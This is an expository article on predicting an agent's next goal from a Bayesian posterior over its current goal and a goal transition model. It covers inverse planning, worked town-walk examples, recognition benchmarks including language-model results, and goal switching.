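# Predicting an Agent's Next Goal from Its Current Goal and a Transition Model

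## What is being predicted, and the formula that predicts it

Next-goal prediction means estimating what an agent will try to achieve once it is done with its current goal. An observer first uses the agent's behaviour so far to estimate the probability of each possible current goal. The observer then combines these probabilities with how likely each goal is to follow another, which gives the probability of each possible next goal. The first step has a large literature in psychology and artificial intelligence. The second step is a single formula from probability theory, and most of the difficulty is in estimating its inputs.

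Suppose a woman is walking through a small town at midday to a café, a library or a gym. Afterwards she will go either to her office or home. A friend sees her walk two blocks and turn a corner. He has a parcel for her and wants to know whether to leave it at her house.

The walker is the agent and her friend is the observer. The state is what matters about the world at one moment, here where she is standing and which streets are open. An action is something she does that may change the state, such as walking one block north. Her trajectory, or path, is the states and actions the observer has seen so far, and it usually ends before she reaches a destination.

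A goal is a state of the world that the agent is acting to reach. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) makes this precise by giving each action a small penalty until the agent reaches the goal, so a rational agent gets there as quickly and efficiently as it can. In most examples the goal is a place, but the paper also briefly describes a head chef whose goal is to prepare every dish on the menu well and quickly.

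Researchers in artificial intelligence call the task of inferring an agent's current goal "goal recognition". *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a goal recognition problem as having four parts: a description of the domain in which the agent plans, the initial state, a finite list of candidate goals (the candidate set), and an ordered sequence of observed actions. The true goal is in the candidate set, but the observer doesn't know which one it is. For the walker, the set contains the café, the library and the gym, so we are assuming that she is going to one of those three places. If she is going to the dentist instead, calculations over this set can't reveal it.

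Before he sees her walk, the friend already has some idea of her habits. Suppose his prior is 0.5 for the café and 0.25 each for the library and gym. He then estimates the likelihoods, which are how probable the walk he observed would be if she were heading for each place. Suppose these are 0.09 for the café, 0.14 for the library and 0.08 for the gym. They don't have to add up to one, because each is the probability of the same walk given a different destination. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.045, 0.035 and 0.020, and then rescales the results to add up to one. The resulting posterior is 0.45 for the café, 0.35 for the library and 0.20 for the gym. The walk fits the library best, but the café's higher prior keeps it slightly ahead. Good likelihoods require a model of how people plan their routes.

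### Next action, current destination, next goal

At the corner the friend could predict several things about the walker, and they are easy to mix up.

He could predict her next action. This is often the easiest prediction, but getting it right can mean very little. If the café and the library both lie to the north, he can be almost certain that she will walk north without having any idea which she wants. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* reports the same effect in everyday routines. The 2026 study has separate targets for the next few actions (stand up, open a box, put on a jacket), the activities still to come, and the overall intention, a morning routine. Early in an episode, the next action often still belongs to the activity already under way, so the immediate context is nearly enough to predict it. A high score on next actions is therefore poor evidence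 of being able to predict what the person will do an hour later.

He could also predict her current destination, the place where her present walk will end. Much of what is called destination prediction does this. In *Predestination*, Krumm and Horvitz (2006) divided the Seattle area into 1,600 square cells, each a kilometre on a side, and predicted, partway through a driver's trip, the cell where it would end. In ordinary speech, that cell is where the driver is "going next", but this report calls it the current goal because the driver is already pursuing it.

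The next goal is the one the agent takes up once the current one is done. The networks in *Bayesian Models for Keyhole Plan Recognition in an Adventure Game* (Albrecht, Zukerman and Nicholson, 1998) predicted a player's current goal, next action and next location, but not the goal after the current one.

Baker and colleagues open their paper with a scene that shows how the cases can look alike to an observer. A woman walking down a street suddenly pauses, turns, and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to the same place, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand the observer didn't know about, such as posting a letter, and rushed off to her next goal. Only in the last case does she have a *next* goal in the sense used here, a goal that follows a completed one. A change of mind abandons a goal before it is completed, and it needs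 a separate model.

### Two different things called a transition model

Each of the two steps relies on something that a researcher might call a "transition model", and confusing them makes the whole problem unintelligible.

The environment model gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and the agent's action. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) write it as P(next state | state, action), separate from the prior over goals and the rule by which the agent picks its actions. In the town, for example, walking north from the fountain leads to the bridge, unless the bridge is shut. The friend needs this model to infer the current goal, because he can't judge whether a turn makes sense for somebody going to the library until he knows where the turn leads. If the bridge is closed, a detour that would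 otherwise be strong evidence against the library is no evidence against it.

The goal transition model gives the probability that the agent's next goal is *j* when its current goal is *i*, written T(*j* | *i*). It describes a person's habits, such as always going home after the gym, and contains no information about streets. One walker's transition model may therefore be quite wrong for her sister, even though the same street map may work for everyone in town.

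The algorithm in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) tracks a moving target, such as a drone, whose destination is unknown. It models the target's movement and its goals separately. One equation gives the probability of the target's next position given its present position and goal, with wasteful moves less probable than efficient ones. This equation combines the choice of action with the action's effect. A separate matrix, H, gives the probability that the target's goal at the next moment is *j* if its goal now is *i*. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021), a study of people steering a robot from a distance, has a similar matrix of goal-to-goal probabilities and calls it simply the "transition model", a term that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use for something else.

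These matrices are similar to T, but they apply at every time step, whereas T applies once per completed goal. In the robot study, the operator keeps the same goal with probability 1 − Δ and switches to each of the other N − 1 goals with probability Δ/(N − 1). This is a reasonable way to let an observer notice that the operator has changed goals, but it doesn't help predict which goal will come next, because all the alternatives are equally likely.

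### Deriving the formula

The friend has a posterior over current goals and wants a probability for each next goal. On the assumption that the walker has exactly one current goal, and that it is in the candidate set, "she goes home next" splits into separate cases: café now and home next, library now and home next, gym now and home next. The probability of going home is the sum over these cases. For any next goal *j*,

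P(next = *j* | path) = Σᵢ P(current = *i* and next = *j* | path)

The probability of a pair is the probability of its first member times the probability of its second member given the first:

P(next = *j* | path) = Σᵢ P(current = *i* | path) × P(next = *j* | current = *i*, path)

So far this is bookkeeping, and it holds for any agent with one goal at a time and a complete candidate set. The last factor is awkward, though. It is the probability that she goes home next given that she is bound for the café *and* has walked exactly this way, and nobody has enough records of exactly this walk to estimate it. The usual remedy is an assumption: once the current goal is fixed, the path carries no further information about the next one. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It lets the observer drop the path from the last factor, which then becomes T(*j* | *i*):

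**P(next = *j* | path) = Σᵢ P(current = *i* | path) × T(*j* | *i*)**

This is the next-goal formula. It assumes that the path affects the prediction only through the current goal, though the path still matters a great deal. The assumption fails when the way she walks to the café depends on where she plans to go afterwards.

Other papers use the same kind of sum with a different last factor. Baker and colleagues predict an agent's future *actions* by averaging over goals, weighting what the agent would do under each goal by that goal's posterior probability. Yin and colleagues compute the probability of each goal at the next time step by summing over the goals the target might have had at the previous one. *Individual Mobility Prediction* (2021) is closest to the present case. It treats a traveller's activities as hidden and tries to predict the duration and location of the next one. Its derivation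 also starts from conditional independence, then sums over the possible activities using the transition probabilities between them.

### The town example, worked through

Suppose the friend knows her habits well enough to fill in the goal transition model. After the café, she goes to the office with probability 0.6 and home with probability 0.4. After the library, the probabilities are 0.1 for the office and 0.9 for home. After the gym, she always goes home.

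| Current goal | Posterior | Office next | Home next | Adds to office | Adds to home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.270 | 0.180 |
| Library | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.035 | 0.315 |
| Gym | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1 | | | **0.305** | **0.695** |

Home comes out at 0.695 and the office at 0.305. The friend should expect her to go home.

Suppose he had instead assumed that she is going to the café because it is the most likely current goal. He would then look up what she does after the café and predict the office, with probability 0.6, whereas the full calculation predicts home from the same numbers. His mistake would be treating the café's probability of 0.45 as if it were 1. There is a 0.55 chance that she is going somewhere else, and after nearly all of those other places she usually goes home.

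If the probabilities of the library and the gym keep their present ratio, he would need to be about 81% sure of the café before the office became the more likely next goal. Below that, the shortcut gives the wrong next goal, even though it may well have the right current one. Even if he were certain of the café, the probability of the office would be only 0.6, because that is the chance that she goes to the office after the café.

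The friend can also be unsure of the current goal but confident about the next one. Suppose he has ruled out the café but thinks the library and the gym are equally likely. That is the most uncertain he can be with two candidates, yet he can still give home a probability of 0.95 as the next goal, because both places usually lead there. Uncertainty between the remaining candidates affects the prediction only if they lead to different next goals.

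So the observer should sum over the whole posterior and pick a single answer, if one is needed, only at the end. Yin and colleagues do this in a simulation that predicts a target's future positions. They divide the simulated paths among the candidate goals in proportion to each goal's posterior probability, so an unlikely goal gets few paths but isn't excluded. Choosing one goal early can also harm later predictions, because Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by a likelihood. A goal whose probability the observer has set to zero stays at zero, however plainly the walker heads towards it later.

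Often an application needs the probability of a goal, not a single answer. Krumm and Horvitz point out that a system in a car could hold back a traffic warning until the driver is likely enough to meet the traffic, or warn a cognitively impaired person about a wrong turn only when the deviation is nearly certain. The friend needs the probability too, because a 0.695 chance that she goes home may be good enough for a paperback but not for a birthday cake.

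### Where the parts come from

The first step grew out of plan recognition. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, placed the problem between psychology and artificial intelligence and presented BELIEVER, a theory of how human observers infer an actor's goal and organize the actions into a plan. Kautz (1991) described plan recognition as the inverse of constructing a plan, and observed that nearly all work on it had dealt with particular domains such as story understanding. Baker and colleagues carried out this inversion using Bayesian inference over a model of rational planning, a method they call inverse planning, and tested it against people's judgments. The second step comes more from work on travel data. By 2003, according to Krumm and Horvitz, Ashbrook and Starner had grouped GPS readings into places and trained Markov models to predict a person's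 most likely next place from the places they had just visited.

Recent work has put much effort into inferring the current goal. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, use a learned model of how agents move to obtain a posterior over goals from part of a continuous path. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, use a simulated pedestrian's path to infer the pedestrian's destination, preferences and beliefs about which places are open. They assume a single goal per episode, so there is no next goal to predict.

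## Inferring the current goal from part of a path

In the town example, the friend used an assumed likelihood for each place to work out where the woman was probably going. Inverse planning is a way to calculate these likelihoods from a map. For each candidate goal, the observer works out how someone with that goal would probably walk, then calculates how probable the observed walk would be.

### From a map to a posterior

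The calculation starts with a separate planning problem for every candidate goal. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a move to a neighbouring square costs 1, or √2 on the diagonal, and standing still also costs 1, so it never pays to dawdle. A planning algorithm finds the lowest total cost of reaching each goal from every square. Write C(*s*, *i*) for the lowest cost of getting from state *s* to goal *i*. The value of an action is minus what it costs to take that action and then follow the best route from wherever it leads:

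Q(*s*, *a*, *i*) = −[cost(*a*) + C(*s*′, *i*)]

Here *s*′ is the state that follows action *a*. If the action's result is uncertain, the observer uses the environment model to average over the possible results.

Next, the observer turns these values into probabilities. If agents always took the best action, a single odd step would rule a goal out completely, and real people take odd steps all the time. The usual remedy is the softmax function, which gives better actions more probability without giving worse ones none:

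P(*a* | *s*, *i*) = exp(β Q(*s*, *a*, *i*)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(*s*, *a*′, *i*))

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent prefers efficient actions. Suppose the walker can go north or east, and the northern route to the café is 50 metres shorter. If the café is her goal and distance is measured in hundreds of metres, she goes north with probability 0.5 when β = 0, 0.62 when β = 1, and 0.88 when β = 4.

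The third step multiplies these probabilities along the path:

P(path | current = *i*) = Πₜ P(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *i*)

The full probability of the path also includes the chance that each action had the effect it did, but that chance is the same for every goal, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The product assumes that each choice is independent of the others, given her position and goal. A walker who misremembers where the library is will make the same mistake at every corner, but the formula treats each repetition as an independent mistake.

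Finally, the observer combines these likelihoods with the priors by Bayes' rule, as before.

People seem to reason in much the same way, at least about simple animations. In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of "aliens" moving through mazes towards one of three marked goals, stopped each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. When an alien went round a solid wall, people thought goals A and B were about equally likely. When it took the same path round a wall with a gap, they rated B lower, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. Over all 99 animations, a model with one fixed goal correlated at 0.82 with people's average judgments, and a version that let the goal change partway reached 0.97.

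### Scoring a goal by its detour

There is a shortcut that needs much less arithmetic. Whenever the walker takes the best action for a goal, she adds nothing to the length of her trip to it. Any other action adds something. The sum of these additions is her detour with respect to that goal:

detour(*i*) = L + C(*x*, *i*) − C(*s*₀, *i*)

L is the distance she has walked, *x* is where she is now and *s*₀ is where she started. The detour is therefore how much longer her whole trip will be than the best trip, even if she makes no more mistakes. The shortcut then makes a goal's likelihood fall exponentially with its detour:

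**P(current = *i* | path) ∝ P(*i*) × exp(−β × detour(*i*))**

Suppose the friend sees the woman on a different walk another day. This time he ignores what he knows about where she usually goes, giving the three places equal priors, and sets β = 1. She has walked 200 metres to a corner. Distances below are in hundreds of metres.

| Current goal | Best route from start | Best route from corner | Detour | exp(−detour) | Posterior |
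|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.45 |
| Library | 4.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.779 | 0.35 |
| Gym | 6.00 | 4.81 | 0.81 | 0.445 | 0.20 |

The friend had this posterior for the first walk too, so with the same goal transition model he should again expect her to go home next.

A different β would change that. At β = 0, each place keeps its prior probability of one third. At β = 10, the friend treats 25 metres out of the way as strong evidence, so the café's probability rises to 0.92 and the office becomes a more likely next goal than home, with probability 0.56. Two observers with the same map and record of her habits can therefore watch the same walk and predict different next goals, only because they disagree about how carefully she picks her routes.

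With this shortcut, the distance already walked, L, is part of every candidate's detour, so it cancels when the friend compares them. For a fixed β, only her starting point and present position matter, so it makes no difference whether she came to the corner directly or went round the duck pond first. This is useful if the friend lost sight of her for a while, but it also means that he ignores any evidence the route itself might contain.

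The shortcut also ignores how many good alternatives she had. Suppose north is the only sensible way to the café, while north and east are equally good ways to the library. If she goes north, the shortcut gives both goals the same score, because north isn't a detour for either. In the full calculation, a very efficient walker goes north with probability close to 1 if she wants the café and about 0.5 if she wants the library, so her choice should roughly double the odds in favour of the café.

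### Two other ways to score a path

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic plan recognition using off-the-shelf classical planners*, compare two plans for each candidate goal. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other is the cheapest plan that doesn't. Let Δ be the cost of the plan without them minus the cost of the plan with them. The likelihood is then

P(observations | *i*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

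If the observed actions take her out of her way, the best plan without them is the best plan overall, so Δ is minus the length of the detour. If they lie on the best route, Δ is how much farther she would have had to go to avoid them. The method improves on the detour score in this second case, because it treats taking the only good route to a place as better evidence than taking one of several. For the library and gym in the table, the likelihoods are 0.44 and 0.31. If there is another route to the café that is just as short, Δ is 0 and the café's likelihood is 0.5, which gives it a posterior of 0.40. If the next best route is 100 metres longer, the likelihood rises to 0.73 and the posterior to 0.50.

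The method works with existing planning software, so it can be used for any task that can be described to a planner, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels. It requires solving two planning problems for every candidate goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* notes that this kind of planning is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient general solution, and that recognising goals by planning is no easier.

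Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, give probabilities to whole paths. When actions have predictable effects, a path's probability is proportional to exp(−cost), and the method learns the costs from paths that people have actually taken. Let Z(*s*, *i*) be the sum of exp(−cost) over every path from *s* to goal *i*. The posterior is then

P(current = *i* | path) ∝ P(*i*) × Z(*x*, *i*) / Z(*s*₀, *i*)

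This is very close to the detour score, but it has no separate β because the scale of the learned costs has the same effect. If one route has a much lower cost than all the others, Z is nearly exp(−C) and the two methods give nearly the same result. Otherwise, Z also counts the other good routes. In the example of the two equally good ways to the library, the sum at the starting point includes both, while the sum after she has gone north includes only one. This gives the factor of one half that the detour score missed.

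### Places the agent has never visited

Suppose a florist opened yesterday, 450 metres from the walker's starting point and 260 metres from the corner. Nobody has ever seen her go there, but the friend can add it to his list and calculate a score using her detour of 10 metres with respect to the florist. With equal priors for all four places, the florist gets 0.29, more than the library or the gym. The only new information this calculation requires is the shop's position on the map. The friend still has to think of the florist as a possibility and choose a prior for it, neither of which he can get from watching the walk.

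Suppose he had instead trained a classifier on hundreds of her past walks, each labelled with its destination. The classifier has one output each for the café, the library and the gym, and it divides all the probability among those three. Even if she walks straight to the florist, the classifier can only pick the old destination that her walk most resembles. Doering and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own neural network, whose outputs correspond to 24 known places. They write that handling an open-ended set of places would require replacing those outputs with a component that scores any candidate place from its description.

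Baker and colleagues make a similar point about earlier probabilistic models of action. To use those models, researchers had to specify in advance how likely people with each goal were to take each action, or estimate this from many observations. If we assume the agent is rational, we can calculate these probabilities for new situations. But this is a strong assumption, and most objections to inverse planning are about it.

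### Agents that plan badly

Softmax is an odd model of human error. In this model, the walker knows the best route from every corner but sometimes fails to take it. People often go wrong simply because they didn't think far enough ahead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of an agent in a maze who wants a blue gem behind locked doors. Each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, then finds it can't go any further. An observer can easily tell that it wanted the blue gem. Methods like Ramírez and Geffner's, which assume that the goal is always achievable, can't infer this goal, because no plan that includes the observed actions reaches the gem.

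Their alternative, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, models an agent that plans only a little at a time. The agent explores a limited, randomly varying number of states, favouring those that look promising according to a rough estimate of the distance left. It follows the resulting partial plan to its end and then plans again. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every new observation, guesses that predicted it gain weight and the others lose it. The full algorithm can also drop weak guesses and later propose an abandoned goal again, which helps guard against ruling out the right goal too early. The observer extends a plan only when the agent has gone past the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

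In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal along ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the new algorithm's but only 0.51 with a softmax method's, even though the researchers had focused the softmax method's planning on states that appeared in the test paths. In the gem mazes, which had three possible goals, the new algorithm ranked the true goal first in 74% of problems after a quarter of the path. The softmax method did so in 44% of problems with the focused planning and 33%, which is chance, without it.

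The softmax method did better in a small taxi problem, where it could finish its planning. After three quarters of the path, it was right 92% of the time, against 67% for the new algorithm. Much of the new algorithm's advantage elsewhere arose because the softmax method, without help, couldn't solve the larger problems in the computing time allowed. The researchers had also generated the inefficient test paths using the same model of limited planning, with the same settings, that their algorithm assumed. A fairer test used paths from five people. After three quarters of each path, the algorithm was right 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% in a block-stacking task, so it doesn't depend entirely on having the right model of the planner.

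### Agents of unknown rationality

The friend doesn't know the walker's β, but he can estimate it along with her goal. He gives a prior probability to every combination of a goal and a value of β, updates these probabilities as she walks, and then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that share a goal. High values of β become more probable if she takes an efficient route to at least one of the candidate goals, and low values do if she wanders with respect to all of them. Yin, Lu and Mou take this approach to their moving target, estimating its rationality while they track it.

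Estimating β this way works well if the rest of the model is right, but otherwise the estimate will also reflect the model's other errors. A woman walking purposefully to the dentist will look very careless to an observer who assumes she is going to the café, the library or the gym. Baker and colleagues' results show the same effect. Their fixed-goal model matched people's judgments best at β = 0.5, because it could explain a change of direction only as noise. Their model that let goals change matched best at β = 2.0, because it could explain a change of direction as a change of goal.

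Even for the same model, β can vary with the task. In a second experiment, people saw a longer part of each path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The best β for the changing-goal model fell to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that judging past goals was harder, and that people may have assumed the aliens were noisier because they read in the instructions that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. Either way, β partly describes the observer's uncertainty, so a value measured in one setting may not hold in another.

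### Test paths made by a planner

Researchers often test goal recognition on paths generated by a planning program, since that gives them thousands of examples with a known goal. However, when there are several equally good ways to do a task, such as stacking blocks, a given program may keep producing the same kind of solution.

Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, argue that this has made existing benchmarks too easy. They used a planner to generate five different plans for each goal. They then tested a well-known recogniser that scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that have appeared so far. Landmarks are actions that every plan for a goal must include. In one block-stacking problem, after they removed half of the actions at random, the recogniser identified the right tower for only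 one of the five plans.

Abdelwahed and colleagues measure this by calculating the share of a goal's five versions that the recogniser solves, and they give it credit only if that share reaches a threshold. With a tenth of the actions visible, 57% of the goals it selected were correct when one solved version was enough, and 13% when it had to solve all five. With half the actions visible, the figures were 90% and 54%.

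The researchers read the decline as evidence of planner bias, but a stricter threshold would lower any imperfect recogniser's score. One that solved each version with probability 0.8, independently of the others, would solve all five only about a third of the time, whichever planner had produced them. The comparison with the old benchmark also depends on the threshold. With a tenth of the actions visible, the recogniser's accuracy was 85% on the old data. On the new data it was 76% if the recogniser had to solve all five versions and 89% if it had to solve only one. The tower example does show that success on one plan for a goal may be a poor predictor of success on another. It is still unclear how much of the published accuracy depends on the choice of planner.

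### Agents that hide or signal their goal

So far we have assumed that the walker ignores her friend when choosing a path. If she knows he is watching, she may choose a path to influence what he believes. Researchers call a path deceptive if it misleads the observer about the walker's goal, and legible if it makes that goal obvious early.

The detour score measures how much extra walking deception requires. Suppose the café and the library are both 500 metres from her starting point. She wants the café but first walks 300 metres straight towards the library, which leaves her 420 metres from the café. Her detour is 0 for the library and 220 metres for the café. With equal priors and β = 1, the friend now thinks the library is nine times as likely. In general, the odds she can create in favour of a false goal are at most exp(β × her detour to the real one), so misleading him more strongly requires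 a longer detour.

The length of the detour she needs depends on the β the observer uses. If he uses β = 10, because he assumes she walks very efficiently, she can produce the same nine-to-one odds with a detour of only 22 metres, so an observer who reads a lot into small deviations is easy to fool. She can stay ambiguous without any detour for as long as the best routes to the two places are the same.

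The friend can allow for deception by considering both "she is going to the library" and "she is going to the café and wants me to think it's the library". This protects him from overconfidence but makes the path less informative, because a straight walk towards the library now fits both hypotheses. He may learn the truth only when she turns off. She may also expect him to reason like this and plan around it, in which case he needs a model of what she believes about him.

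Signalling causes much less trouble. If the café is slightly to the west of the library, a walker who wants to be understood might cross to the west side of the street early. This adds a little to her trip to the café but would add more to a trip to the library, so an observer with the ordinary model infers the right goal sooner. Her exaggeration misleads him only if there is another possible goal even further west.

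### How well machine observers do

The neural network of Doering and colleagues shows how much accuracy depends on the portion of the path the observer has seen. Their simulated pedestrians choose among 24 destinations of six types, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The network receives ten earlier trips by the same pedestrian, five recent trips and the beginning of the current one. It first estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then combines these estimates with the current path to predict the destination. The researchers trained it on 2,040 trips and tested it on 480 others.

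They compared it with a Bayesian baseline similar to the method described above. The baseline's prior is based on how often the pedestrian has visited each place, and its likelihood assigns a step lower probability the further the pedestrian ends up from the goal. They tuned β on separate data.

| Share of path seen | Network, familiar pedestrians | Bayesian baseline, familiar pedestrians | Network, new pedestrians | Bayesian baseline, new pedestrians |
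|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 71.3% |

The figures are top-1 accuracy, the percentage of trips for which the observer's first choice was the true destination. After a tenth of the path, the network was right 13.9% of the time for familiar pedestrians. Guessing at random would give about 4%. Ranking the places by how often the pedestrian had visited them, without using the current path, gave 12.3%, so nearly all the useful information at that stage was in the prior.

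Doering and colleagues treat the baseline as an approximate upper limit, because the simulated pedestrians follow nearly shortest paths, as the baseline assumes. The network still did slightly better for familiar pedestrians when given 40% to 60% of the path. But for new pedestrians the baseline was ahead by the halfway point, and near the end it was well ahead for both groups. When the assumption about how people move is correct, a simple planning model can beat a network that has to learn this from examples. The test doesn't show how the two would compare on real pedestrians, who sometimes stop along the way.

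The network's lead over other networks is also uncertain. One of the others had the same inputs and training signals but didn't have to pass its prediction through explicit estimates of preferences and beliefs. In the main comparison, it scored 31.5% at the halfway point, compared with 36.3% for the first network. But in five separate training runs with different random starting points, it averaged 25.3%, compared with 19.6% for the first network.

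Another approach is to prompt a large language model, which requires no planner or classifier built for the task. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* compared four such models with the landmark method on block stacking, a simple campus problem, deliveries by truck, and robots moving containers at a dock. Each prompt contained one goal recognition problem, with about 14 candidate goals on average. The model had to score every candidate, with the scores adding up to one, and return the candidate or candidates with the highest score. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it included the true goal.

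| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with 50% | Correct with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

When there is little evidence, GPT-OSS, a small model that anyone can download, is correct more often than the landmark method, but it also returns more goals (4.9 on average, compared with 1.3), and a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. In block stacking with a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS was correct in 63% of problems with a precision of 20%, while the landmark method was correct in 44% with a precision of 38%. A long list of ties doesn't help the friend much, because he needs a probability for each place before he can predict where the woman will go next. With all the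 actions visible, however, GPT-OSS returned only 1.3 goals on average and was nearly as accurate as the landmark method.

GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests, improved only once it had most of the evidence. Qwen returned no usable answer to most problems, so its low scores may reflect difficulty following the required format as much as difficulty recognising goals. GPT-4o did no better when given every action than when given a tenth of them. In Bayesian terms, it had a reasonable prior over goals but hardly used the likelihood of the observed actions.

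These percentages aren't directly comparable to the shares of a path in the pedestrian study. The language models were given actions picked at random from the whole plan, so even a 10% sample might include one from near the end, when the goal is often obvious. An observer who has watched only the first tenth of a walk hasn't seen any of those late steps.

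## Goals that change while the agent is being watched

Suppose the friend watches the woman walk towards the library for ten minutes, then sees her turn round and head for the café. Her goal may have changed, and what he should expect next depends on why it changed. If he assumes instead that she has had one goal all along, he must treat part of her walk as a mistake.

She may have completed an errand, such as dropping a book into the returns box down the street, in which case the goal transition model T applies. Or she may have given up on going to the library because she remembered that it closes early on Wednesdays. T doesn't cover abandoned goals, which she may take up again. She still has the book, so she is more likely to go to the library tomorrow than if she had just been there.

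She may also have confused two goals. If she wanted the café on Mill Street but set off for Mill Lane, her real goal never changed, and the friend should predict what she usually does after the café.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, model this kind of confusion by giving the agent both an original goal and a current one. At each step there is a small chance that the current goal changes, either from the original to something similar or back to the original. They tested the model on animations of an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one animation, the agent wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". People identified the word as soon as the agent had stacked all four letters, despite the wrong order, and stayed confident while it corrected the mistake. An observer who treated every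 change of behaviour as a new goal would have counted two goal changes, although the agent wanted to spell the same word throughout.

### Updating a goal that may have changed

To follow a changing goal, the observer can treat it as the hidden state of a Markov model. In this model, the goal at each step depends only on the goal at the step before, and the observer sees the agent's actions but not the goal that leads to them. The switching matrix M contains the probabilities M(*j* | *i*) that an agent with goal *i* has goal *j* one step later. People usually keep their goals from one step to the next, so most of the probability is on the diagonal, M(*i* | *i*).

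Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, derive the update for a robotic arm that helps the person steering it. Let *b*ₜ₋₁(*i*) be the probability of goal *i* after the first *t* − 1 actions. Before looking at the next action, the observer allows for the possibility that the goal has just changed:

spread(*j*) = Σᵢ *b*ₜ₋₁(*i*) × M(*j* | *i*)

This adds up all the ways the agent could have come to have goal *j*. It assumes that once we know the previous goal, the earlier path has no bearing on whether the agent switches. The observer then weighs each goal by how well it explains the new action:

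*b*ₜ(*j*) ∝ spread(*j*) × P(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *j*)

This is Bayes' rule again. The spread probabilities are the prior, and the likelihood can come from inverse planning, as before. The observer rescales the result to add up to one and uses it as the starting point for the next action, so the observer doesn't have to store the path.

Suppose an agent has one of two goals, A or B. The observer gives A a probability of 0.9, and the agent's next step is four times as likely under B as under A. If goals can't change, the step lowers the odds on A from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 0.69. Now suppose the agent has a 0.25 chance of switching goals at each step. Accounting for a possible switch lowers the probability of A to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70 and raises that of B to 0.30. Multiplying these by the step's relative likelihoods, 1 and 4, gives 0.70 for A and 1.20 for B, so the probability of A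 falls to 0.37.

If the agent keeps taking steps like this one, the probability of A changes as follows:

| Steps favouring B | A, if goals can't change | A, with switching probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The observer who allows for goal switching changes his mind sooner than one who assumes a fixed goal, but he never becomes as sure. Before every step, he moves a quarter of B's probability back to A, so steps of this strength can't bring A's probability below about 0.096.

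Allowing for goal changes helps much more after a long walk. Suppose the agent has been heading for A for so long that the observer gives A a probability of 0.9999. If the observer assumes that goals can't change, the agent must take seven steps towards B before B becomes the more likely goal. With a switching probability of 0.02, it must take three.

This matters for Jain and Argall's robot, because helping someone towards the wrong goal can be worse than not helping. The robot measures its confidence by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals, and gives no help if the gap is 0.3 or less. After the first step towards B in the example, the gap is 0.38 if the model assumes goals can't change, so the robot would still move the arm towards A. With a switching probability of 0.25, the gap is 0.26 and the robot would leave the person in control.

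### How often to expect a change

The right switching probability depends on the length of a step. If the walker has a 10% chance of changing her goal in any given minute, a friend who updates once a second should use a switching probability of about 0.18% per step.

Robotics researchers often use much higher values. Jain and Argall set the switching probability to 0.1. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition in Remote Mobile Robot* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2021) uses 0.2 for people steering a robot from a distance. Taken literally, 0.2 means that an operator keeps a goal for five updates on average, which seems too short for someone driving a robot across a building. The number makes more sense as the rate at which the observer discounts old evidence. A high value also limits the damage from errors in the rest of the observer's model, because a mistake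 about an early action doesn't affect the estimate for long.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, avoid choosing a constant. In their model, the chance that the agent picks its goal afresh after step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), so it is a half after the first step, a third after the second and a hundredth after the ninety-ninth. The probability that it never does so in *t* steps is then

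1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *t*/(*t* + 1) = 1/(*t* + 1)

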